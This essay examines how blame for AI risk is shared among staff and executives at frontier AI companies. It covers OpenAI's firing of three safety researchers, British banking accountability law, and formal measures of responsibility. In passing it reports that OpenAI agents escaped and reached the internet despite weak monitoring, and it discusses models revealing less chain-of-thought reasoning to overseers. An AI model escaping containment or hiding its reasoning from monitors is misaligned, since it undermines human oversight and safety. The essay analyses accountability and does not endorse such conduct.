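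Robinson left in late September and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards makes regular failures inevitable, and that the failures get worse as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company holds models back when it needs to. It had canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared.

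Robinson had written some of the documents meant to restrain OpenAI, yet he concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. That work put him in a good position to judge, but people who thought they were succeeding from the inside would have been less likely to leave and write an essay about it.

### Political money and policy

The case that staff changed OpenAI's politics is stronger. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, and had planned to give $25 million more. In September he told staff that the couple had no plans to give the additional money. He wrote that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here", according to an internal message that Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes from *The New York Times*.

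Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits employees with Brockman's reversal, based on internal Slack messages. Greg Casar, a congressman who had campaigned against the group, said "the pressure is working", meaning pressure from progressives. Both could have contributed, but Brockman's own explanation was mainly about his colleagues. The effect on elections was limited, since the first $25 million had already gone. In late October the group was still spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

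OpenAI's staff also say they helped to move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company. But an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policies ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi adds that executives had begun to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

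Staff seem to have had less success with security. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak security and monitoring before some of the agents escaped. Nobody has published what the executives did in response, but it did not prevent the escape. Executives may find it easier to give way on donations, because canceling one doesn't set a company back against its rivals, whereas better security can delay its next model.

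Staff also need to hear about a plan in time to object. That autumn, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that would have let the government halt a dangerous training run only through the Commerce Secretary and a single court. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and other global problems, thought the secrecy had made it very hard for insiders to object. After outsiders attacked the draft, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. Wiblin still thinks staff pressure works, because companies fear losing talented employees who decide they work for "the bad guys".

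### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang, a program manager, had coined the term "pacing" that the petition made popular.

All three wanted AI companies to preserve a way of monitoring their models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning would be harder to check. On 1 September the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

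OpenAI began investigating who had leaked this. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times.

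In their letter of 8 October, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking the story. They said they had no motive, because the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. They gave a separate account for each person:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies during an investigation so unusual that the company was still writing the rules for it.
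- Balesni had discussed his work with board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside auditors, to preserve the monitoring of its models, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups.

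OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement, printed in full by the Financial Express, that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said they had supported the three researchers' work and would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and said they were finalizing contracts with outside assessors. They did not describe the breach, because they generally keep employment matters private.

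OpenAI later told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

The public evidence does not establish that OpenAI retaliated against the researchers, or that they betrayed its trust. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and it may be unable to describe the alleged breach in public without revealing a secret. But it could have told the researchers privately, and they say it never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak plausibly calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but the setting also erases messages that could have cleared him. Greenblatt denies passing any secrets to *The Information*. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*,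 Balesni wrote on X that part of him wished it was just a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

The dismissals can frighten other staff whatever OpenAI's motive was. An employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke may decide to avoid outside auditors, and Korbak says former colleagues have said they are now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak in April 2024. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. California's SB 53 may not reassure staff, because it protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not conversations with an outside auditor.

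In November, Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI would give four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to experimental models, training data and source code. But Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed beforehand, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or its intellectual property. OpenAI has therefore partly followed the researchers' first recommendation. Press reports up to mid-November do not mention any of the three getting their jobs back.

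### Who is hard to replace

Brookings argues that staff have power because few people have their skills. An AI technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, although the number has since grown. Curi reports that companies have offered the most sought-after researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. But Brookings concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the enormous training budgets, and that others replace those who resign.

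The number of people who refuse matters as much as their skill. If a company needs nine of the 12 employees who know how to keep a very large training run from failing, the run can continue after three of them refuse to work on it. A fourth refusal would stop it until the company finds someone else, which could take months. The first three could each say that their own refusal had not stopped the run, but the fourth person's refusal would not have stopped it without theirs.

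The same company might have 300 engineers who write ordinary software and whom it can replace within weeks. Perhaps 100 of them would have to leave together to cause a similar delay, and they would find it much harder to trust one another to go through with it. Any one of these engineers has a fairly good claim that she can't change the company's plans. The training specialist's claim is much weaker, particularly if she has never asked her 11 colleagues what they think.

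Staff with scarce skills have leverage only over work that needs those skills. Korbak and Balesni had unusual expertise, but OpenAI could train its next model without them. Safety researchers have a different sort of influence, because they can explain a danger convincingly and a company that has lost them may find it harder to persuade regulators and recruits that it is careful. The staff who can most directly delay a model are those who make it more capable, and their job often doesn't include safety.

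Executives can also act before a fourth specialist refuses. They can fire the first, move the second to another project, restrict who hears about the run and offer the rest more shares. If a dismissal leaves colleagues afraid to talk, it is harder for any of the 12 to find out whether the others would also refuse. Staff have real influence when they act together, but executives have considerable control over whether they can, which is the main reason to doubt that talent holds the power in AI companies.

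### When AI does the research

Brookings predicts that the power of AI researchers "will only grow over time" as the technology becomes more powerful. That prediction could be wrong if AI takes over their work. The Straits Times reports that AI leaders expect recursive self-improvement soon, meaning that AI systems could design and train their successors with little human involvement.

If AI agents did most of the work on the training run, the company might need only three of its 12 specialists. Stopping the run would then take ten refusals instead of four. If the company needed none of them, they could all refuse without any effect. Ordinary software engineers would probably lose their leverage sooner, because they are already easier to replace.

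For a period in between, a few people could have more power than before. If the company kept only four specialists and needed three, two could stop the run. But executives would choose those four, probably from people who had never objected to anything. The company would also have fewer people who might notice a model misbehaving, and they would have less evidence if the model no longer wrote out its reasoning.

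Nobody has measured how automation affects staff influence at AI companies, and humans may remain necessary for longer than the companies expect. A law could preserve some of the staff's leverage, for instance by requiring a named person to approve each training run. Without such a law, staff have a reason to object early, while the company still depends on their work. Coxon told AFP that self-improvement could lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. An engineer who waits until the danger is obvious to refuse may find that the company no longer needs her.

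## The UK Senior Managers Regime: a law that assigns responsibility by rank

A law that made a named person approve each training run would have a precedent in British banking. Since 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to put in writing what each senior executive is responsible for. The aim is to stop executives from saying that a failure was somebody else's job.

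### Why Parliament changed the rules

Several British banks failed or needed rescuing in the 2008 financial crisis, and regulators punished very few of the people who had run them. After HBOS collapsed, having lost billions on bad loans, regulators fined Peter Cummings, its head of corporate lending, but neither of the chief executives he had worked under. In 2012, after evidence emerged that banks had rigged the Libor interest rate, the government set up a commission of members of both houses of Parliament.

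The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that top bankers had dodged accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It thought the ignorance was partly deliberate, because executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they couldn't see and "promptly donned the blindfolds" (quoted in New Statesman, 2013). Those who couldn't claim ignorance said that everyone had been party to the decision. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing.

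These pleas come from the cog defense, but people at the top were making them. The commission answered that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned", a sentence that the Bank of England adopted in its response. The Bank said that executives could still delegate tasks, but that delegating must not dilute their responsibility.

### Three tiers

The regime now covers most financial firms, and it divides their staff into three groups.

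| Tier | Who is in it | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Chief executives, finance and risk chiefs, chairs and others in the most senior posts | A regulator approves each person beforehand, and a written statement sets out their responsibilities |
| Certified staff | People below that level whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers | The firm checks every year that they are fit for the job and gives them a certificate |
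| Other staff | Almost everyone else, except ancillary staff such as cleaners | Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators |

The conduct rules apply to every tier, and senior managers have extra ones. Junior staff are personally responsible for following the rules, so a clerk who hides losses from a regulator because her manager told her to has still broken them.

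To punish a senior manager for a failure by the firm, a regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The original 2013 law would have made the manager prove that she had taken those steps, but the government abandoned that requirement before regulators could use it.

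The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB, illustrates what "reasonable steps" means for a technical executive. In 2018 TSB moved its customer accounts to a new computer system, which failed so badly that many customers could not use them. The supplier had assured the bank that it was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, found that Abarca had not made sure TSB checked this assurance properly, and fined him £81,620 in 2023.

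Regulators can also censure senior managers or ban them from working in finance. Parliament also created a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years. It applies to a senior manager who makes, or does not stop, a decision that causes a bank to fail, if she knew of the risk and her conduct fell far below a reasonable standard. The commission had recommended a broader offense of reckless misconduct in managing a bank (Church Times, 2013). Prosecutors appear never to have used the narrower offense.

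### The enforcement record

In the regime's first seven years, regulators punished one senior manager under it. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. By the end of that period, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the industry's conduct regulator, had opened 64 investigations, and more than half were unfinished, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*.

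According to later FCA figures, which run into 2024, two of the investigations of senior managers it had closed since January 2022 ended in a fine or public censure, and 28 ended in no formal action. Another 23 investigations were still open.

In September 2026 the FCA fined Jeffrey Dawkins, the former chief executive of Vector Wealth, £269,333 and banned him from the industry for acting as a paid front man for a disqualified director. It also banned another former senior manager, Kadi Kanizi, and imposed a £20,000 fine, because investors had not received proper warnings about risky bonds. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes in *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026) that a manager who misunderstands her own statement of responsibilities is still accountable for what is in it. But the case involved dishonesty and £4 million of losses, so it is little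 evidence of how well the regime handles a complicated decision at a large bank.

The low numbers could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators struggle to prove their cases. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2025) claims that the regime is widely thought to have made financial firms safer, and that several countries have imitated it. This is weak evidence, because the PRA helps run the regime. However, the number of fines is also an incomplete measure, since it would not reflect any unsuitable candidates whom firms never put forward because a regulator would have to approve them.

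### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government began consulting on how to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable. The first changes took effect in April 2026 and were small. For example, the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) let firms certify staff by email instead of on paper.

The regulators proposed much larger changes on 22 October 2026. The proposals would abolish certification and let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments, such as the head of internal audit, instead of seeking approval, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Chief executives, chairs and the heads of finance and risk would still need approval. So would heads of operations, because of the dangers from AI and cyber incidents. Firms would keep their statements of responsibilities up to date but would no longer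 routinely send them to the regulators.

Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that certification covers about 139,000 people and that the FCA estimates the whole package would cut firms' annual compliance costs of £434.5 million by around 53 percent. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA also accepts it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry about letting firms vet their own senior people. The plans depend on a bill that was before the House of Commons in late November, and the regulators hope to put them into effect in the second half of 2027.

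### Guilt without knowledge: United States v. Park

American law is stricter toward executives in a few areas. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970, federal inspectors warned him of unsanitary conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse, and they later found rodents at another in Baltimore. A company lawyer told Park that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem, but inspectors still found signs of rodents when they returned in March 1972. Acme pleaded guilty to food-safety offenses. Park went to trial, where he was convicted on five counts and fined $250.

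The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew about it. An officer could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. Three justices dissented because the trial judge had not told the jurors to convict only if they found Park at least careless. Park had received warnings, so his conviction was less harsh than the rule allowed.

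At the Zyklon B trial, the judge advocate advised that a defendant who knew about the crime was not guilty unless he also had influence over it. Under *Park*, a person with influence over a violation can be guilty without knowing about it. This is easier to accept for a minor offense with a small fine than for a serious crime, but two egg-company executives each received three months in jail after their eggs spread salmonella in 2010, although prosecutors did not claim that they had known the eggs were contaminated.

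Courts have applied the rule mainly to laws that protect public health and safety, such as those on food and drugs. It would apply to an AI executive only if a legislature made something like releasing an untested model an offense and courts then extended the rule to that offense.

### Whom the AI laws bind

AI laws mostly regulate companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also places most of its duties on companies. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but it gives individual staff and executives almost no duties.

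The EU AI Act places its main duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A company that supplies general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models promise to give a board committee oversight of the most serious risks and to make particular executives responsible for managing them. This resembles the UK regime's statement of responsibilities, but the regulator still fines the company.

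California came closer to personal accountability with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement that the company was complying. Legislators removed an earlier provision under which a false statement could have been perjury.

If regulators fine only the company, its shareholders pay, whoever made the decision. A $1 million fine would also be small for a company as valuable as Anthropic.

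### A tiered scheme for AI companies

Suppose a law required each frontier AI company to give a regulator a short list of executives, each responsible for one area, such as release decisions, safety testing, security or incident reporting. In the hospital example, the chief executive approved the release without knowing that a team lead had cut the testing. Under this law, the executive responsible for testing would need a reliable way of hearing about such cuts, and if she had none, the fact that nobody told her would be evidence against her.

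The list would also have shown who decided when and how to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The team that saw OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May would have known whom to warn, and that person would have had a strong personal reason to act. A conduct rule against misleading regulators would give an engineer grounds to refuse an improper instruction, much as a professional license does for a doctor.

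The middle tier would be harder to design. The training researcher in the hospital example manages nobody, yet her method made the model much more capable, and a list based on rank would leave her out. Britain's certification rules are based on how much harm a job could do, so similar rules could include her. But a yearly certificate that she is honest and competent would not show whether her method was safe.

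The scheme would also miss much of the risk created by the race between AI companies. A British senior manager is responsible for a failure by the firm only if the firm has broken a rule, and few rules apply to AI companies. An executive who lawfully released a dangerous model would usually not be held responsible. Regulators might also judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies do, so a one-week test may look reasonable if every rival tests for a week. A legislature would have to set a minimum standard for testing as well as name the person responsible for meeting it.

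Punishment after the event is also a poor safeguard against a catastrophe that may kill thousands of people, perhaps including the regulators. Britain's criminal offence of causing a bank to fail has the same limitation. For AI, the parts of the regime that work beforehand, such as approving executives and requiring them to know what their staff know, would be more useful.

Naming an executive would not clear the staff below her either. If the law made her responsible for a safety test, an engineer who knowingly helped to falsify the result would still share the blame. Such a law would mainly protect employees who had done their jobs honestly and reported what they saw.

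### Driving good people out, or producing paperwork

Critics of personal liability say it scares off good candidates. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), which summarizes 58 responses to the government's consultation, several firms reported that the regime deters foreign candidates for senior jobs, particularly Americans. Most respondents were financial firms or their trade associations, which gain from lighter rules, and the document gives no figures for how many people turned jobs down. Some of those people may have been unwilling to be accountable for their decisions, in which case losing them did little harm.

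The objection is more serious for the head of safety testing at an AI company. If the law made him responsible for safety but the chief executive set the launch date, he would take the blame for a schedule he didn't control. Careful people would be the first to refuse such a job, and whoever took it would be a moral crumple zone. The law should either assign responsibility to someone who can delay a release or give that power to the person it names.

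The complaint about paperwork is better supported. Firms told HM Treasury that yearly certification meant thousands of individual assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. A small minority said certification encourages accountability below the top tier, but the regulators now want to abolish it. The criticism is much weaker against the top tier, which the government and regulators intend to keep. Ten or twelve statements of responsibilities would not overwhelm an AI company, but checking every engineer each year would take a lot of time and probably reveal little.

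Executives might also protect themselves with paperwork. An executive responsible for testing could make every team lead sign a promise that the tests were adequate, and produce the signatures if something went wrong. That would push the blame down to people with less authority. Regulators could prevent this by holding executives to the standard they applied to Abarca, who should have made sure that TSB checked its supplier's assurances before relying on them.

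## Grading one employee's blame: a formula, an example and the dispute over AI staff

Britain's regime sorts bank staff into three tiers, but two people in the same tier can deserve very different amounts of blame. Anyone who thinks blame comes in degrees has to explain how to set them. *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, proposes a numerical measure. It makes the plea "my part was too small to matter" precise enough to check, though it can't show whether an engineer at an AI company has done wrong.

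### Counting the people who would have to act

Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G in an election by six votes to five. Any one of Mr. B's supporters could have changed the result by switching sides. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed it, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them is responsible for his victory. To solve this, Chockler and Halpern count how many other votes would have to change before one person's vote decided the result. In the 11–0 election the number is five, because five switches would make it 6–5.

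The formula for a person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice would decide the outcome. Each of Mr. B's voters scores 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. Someone who did not help cause the outcome, such as a voter for Mr. G, scores 0.

The degree of blame also depends on what the person believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But each man fired believing there was a one-in-ten chance that his shot would kill, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In general, the degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible beforehand, weighted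 by how likely each seemed.

A judge might prefer to grade blame by what the person should have believed. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has a degree of blame of 0 if judged by his own beliefs, but a high one if judged by the beliefs he would have had after reading the medical literature and checking his patient's blood pressure. An AI engineer who has never thought seriously about whether her work is dangerous is in a similar position, and a low score based on her own beliefs would not clear her.

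### A training run that nobody stopped

An AI company is about to start a training run that some of its staff think is dangerous. The run will go ahead unless the chief executive cancels it, three of the five directors vote against it, or 30 of the 100 engineers it depends on refuse to work on it. Nobody objects, and the run goes ahead.

| Person | Others who would have to object first | Degree of responsibility |
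|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0 | 1 |
| Each director | 2 | 1/3 |
| Each engineer | 29 | 1/30 |

An engineer probably wouldn't know that it takes exactly 30 refusals. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 10 or 30 would be enough. If it takes 10, she needs nine others and her score is 1/10. If it takes 30, her score is 1/30. Her degree of blame is the average, 1/15. She is twice as much to blame as a colleague who is sure that it takes 30, because she thought there was an even chance that 10 people could stop the run.

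The scores also change as other people act. If 20 engineers have already refused, stopping the run takes only nine more refusals besides hers, and her score rises from 1/30 to 1/10. If 29 have refused, her score is 1. So an engineer who does the same work all year can become more responsible for the run because her colleagues have begun to refuse. This seems right, since it has become easier for her to stop the run.

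Company rules can have the same effect. Under OpenAI's rule on urgent alerts, one team can pause an agent's activity without waiting for anyone else. A team that sees such an alert and lets the agent continue scores 1 for what happens next, even if its members are junior.

### Adding the cost of refusing

These scores would be the same for a millionaire and for someone who would lose her visa if she refused. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a way to include what a person would lose by refusing. In one example, Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob did nothing, and Tom died. Bob's choice determined whether Tom lived, but we don't usually blame him.

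Their calculation starts with how much more likely the bad outcome was, given what the person did, than it would have been if she had done something else. It then multiplies that difference by

(N − extra cost) / N

where the extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost her, and N is a number larger than the cost of any of her options. If the alternative costs nothing extra, the fraction is 1 and her blame stays the same. If the alternative costs nearly as much as N, the fraction is close to 0, which is why Bob is hardly to blame.

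The result depends on N, which someone has to choose. If we put the visa holder's loss at 60 and N at 100, the fraction is 0.4, so the loss removes 60% of her blame. If N is 1,000, the fraction is 0.94 and the loss removes only 6%. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the reduction is "somewhat subjective". The formula is still useful because it requires a judge to state how much weight such losses get and to apply the same weight to everyone.

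People usually have more than two options, so the calculation compares what a person did with each alternative and takes the highest result. Suppose the visa holder knows that her company is about to release a model after cutting its safety test short, and she says nothing. She could have resigned or used an anonymous reporting channel.

| What she could have done | Fall in the chance of a release | Extra cost, with N = 100 | Blame for not doing it |
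|---|---|---|---|
| Resign | 2 percentage points | 60 | 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 |
| Report anonymously | 1.5 percentage points | 5 | 0.015 × 0.95 = 0.014 |

I made these numbers up. Resigning would have done slightly more good than reporting, but she is more to blame for failing to report, because reporting would have been much easier. More generally, a person who can't afford to resign doesn't get a low blame score if she also ignored an easier way to help.

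The two papers can't be combined by multiplying the engineer's 1/15 by the cost fraction, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply that fraction to a difference in probability, which can be very different from 1/(k + 1). With a fraction of 0.4, multiplying would reduce her blame to about 1/37. But if she is certain that none of her colleagues will refuse, her own refusal can't change the probability that the run goes ahead, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure her blame is 0 even before we consider the cost.

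Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the problem with a group of fishermen who know that the fish will run out unless nearly all of them catch less. If each man has good reason to expect the others to carry on as before, his own restraint would achieve almost nothing, so none of them is much to blame for the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting". If we treat the fishermen as a single agent, that agent is almost fully to blame, and they think that Chockler and Halpern's measure might help to divide the blame among its members. They leave the details to future research, so the combined figure of 1/37 is only a reasonable guess.

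AI companies are in much the same position as the fishermen. Each one can say that its rivals would carry on if it stopped. If that is true, almost nobody is to blame for the race under a measure based only on differences in probability.

### What the numbers leave out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intention out of their formula for blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose a separate test: roughly, a person intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her act been unable to affect it. Almost nobody at an AI company intends a catastrophe by this test, since they would train the same model even if it could never hurt anyone. The test therefore separates AI staff from murderers, but it does little to rank the staff against one another.

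The formula ignores the duties that come with a person's job. If one of the 100 engineers is employed to warn the company about dangerous training runs and fails to do so, her score is still 1/30, the same as the other engineers', although they had no such duty. The chief executive's score is 1 whether he studied the risks for a month or never asked about them.

*Unequal contributions.* Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Their basic measure gives both people the same score, so they suggest giving larger contributions more weight. If one researcher's refusal would delay the training run as much as ten ordinary engineers' refusals, she would need only 20 ordinary engineers to join her, and her weighted score would be 10/(20 + 10), or 1/3. That is the same as a director's score, although the researcher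 manages nobody, so influence can differ greatly from rank. An accurate weight would be hard to find.

An engineer's influence depends partly on how likely others are to join her. A score of 1/30 means she would need 29 other people, but it doesn't measure whether she could get them. Twenty-nine friends who already share her doubts are much easier to recruit than 29 strangers who saw a colleague fired last week. Her real influence is much smaller with the strangers, and an executive who fires people for objecting has helped to reduce it.

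The scores don't add up to one. In the example they total 6, with 1 for the chief executive, 5/3 for the directors together and 10/3 for the engineers together. So the chief executive's full score doesn't leave the engineers with nothing. Robert Nozick made the same point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denying that responsibility is like a bucket that empties as we hand it out. American courts often reason this way too. If two people's rocks break a $100 bottle and one person can't pay, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

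The scores are better read as a measure of how close each person came to being able to decide the matter than as shares of responsibility. Dividing them all by six would make them add up to one, but it would give the chief executive a sixth of the responsibility and the engineers more than half, although he could have stopped the run with one email and they would have needed to organize 30 people.

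This matters for whether a tiny share of responsibility for an enormous harm is still tiny. The scores in the example are for letting the run go ahead, and they are the same whether it might leak some emails or kill a million people. Suppose the run has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, which makes 1,000 expected deaths. Multiplying that by an engineer's score of 1/30 seems to make her responsible for about 33 deaths. But doing the same for all 106 people gives 6,000 deaths, six times the expected total, so 33 can't be her share of the deaths. Even so, it would be strange if the size of the harm made no difference. A score of 1/30 for a risk like this should trouble her far more than a score of 1 for breaking a window.

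### Thompson and the public on rank

The formula works well with Dennis Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands, which is to describe the outcome more narrowly. In the hospital example, most of the model's contributors would have low scores for its release, but the team lead scores 1 for the cut in safety testing, because it would not have happened without him. An engineer can have a low score for a whole project and a high one for a decision within it, so she should be wary of quoting only the low one.

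Thompson would probably object to basing the level of blame on the number of contributors. If 200 engineers were essential to the run and 60 had to refuse, each one's score would halve, though each would be doing the same work with the same knowledge. A company could reduce everyone's score just by hiring more people, which is acceptable in a measure of influence but much harder to accept in a measure of how badly someone has behaved.

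Members of the public also blame people by rank, but for a different reason. In 1971 an American court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The social psychologists Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton discuss a 1971 national survey in *Crimes of Obedience* (1989). Most respondents disapproved of the trial, and about half said they would shoot unarmed villagers if ordered to. Many thought it unfair to punish a lieutenant for the failures of his superiors.

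Hamilton and the law professor Joseph Sanders later asked people to judge invented cases. In *Everyday Justice* (1992), they compared residents of Detroit and two Japanese cities and found that Americans paid more attention to what a person had done and intended, and the Japanese to the person's role and relationships. They also surveyed people in Washington, Moscow and Tokyo about wrongdoing inside companies. Respondents tended to hold an employee less responsible for an act her boss had ordered than for one she had decided on herself.

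These respondents would blame the chief executive more than the engineer, and the formula gives the same ranking. But the engineer's score is low because she would need 29 other people to stop the run, whereas the public would excuse her because someone told her to do it. If she could stop the run alone and her manager ordered her not to, her score would be 1, and many people would still go easy on her. I think the formula is closer to the truth here, since she could refuse the order without losing much. The Calley survey is a good reason not to treat public opinion as the standard, because so many people were willing to excuse a massacre. It does suggest that a jury would be more lenient with AI staff than most of their critics are.

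### "The answer is always no"

The strictest critics think almost nobody should work at a frontier AI company. Software engineers often ask one writer about such jobs, and he always advises against them. He thinks the companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that nobody knows how to control them. On that view, joining is one of the worst mistakes a person can make.

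He rejects the usual reasons for making exceptions. People who hope to warn the public from the inside won't have the most important information, because companies keep it for senior staff. They can blow the whistle only once, and because the danger grows gradually, they may keep waiting for clearer evidence until it is too late. People who hope to change the company's direction will be working against its commercial interests. Many safety-minded staff have already left OpenAI, which he takes as a sign that such efforts usually fail. The staff successes of 2026 are some evidence against him, but they concerned donations and regulation more than the pace of development.

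*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* extends the criticism to safety researchers. It argues that techniques for inspecting and controlling models also make them easier to sell, and that research into dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them. Safety researchers are also trying to invent general methods of containing models while other engineers keep making the models more complicated. These effects are plausible, but the argument holds only if they outweigh the good the research does, and nobody has measured either.

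A milder charge is negligence. One critic of Anthropic said he did not think all its employees were bad, and that some of its research might be very helpful. But he thought they had a serious obligation to find out whether the company was working toward something terrible, and to object if its leaders lobbied against regulation. This is close to the duty to ask that Luban and his colleagues defended. Negligence is much easier to prove than the stricter charges, since no one has to show that a catastrophe is likely. An employee can also answer the charge by describing what she has looked into and what she has said, which would not answer the stricter critics.

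Antonin also stresses that Jacob Coxon was an engineer "like most of us", not a chief executive or a famous scientist, and that he left two months before his equity vested. Antonin thinks this means others can't claim that refusing is only for important people. But Coxon had already earned shares at OpenAI, so his example proves little about staff who have no savings.

### "It's complicated"

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the answer depends on the job, the company and the person. It drew on three surveys of people it considers experts.

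Like the critics, it says the great majority of roles, including those in marketing, product design and research on more powerful models, are likely to mainly make the company more successful and speed up AI. It advises people to avoid these roles unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". But it says some jobs in safety research, information security and policy are among the most useful anywhere, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall, because safety staff there can study the newest models and work with the people who build them.

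80,000 Hours also thinks that, among technical jobs, building ever larger models does the most to speed up AI and adapting a finished model for customers does less. By that reasoning, two engineers with the same rank and salary can deserve different amounts of blame. The distinction has become less useful since August 2024, when the organization last substantially updated the article, because companies now do much more to improve models after the initial training.

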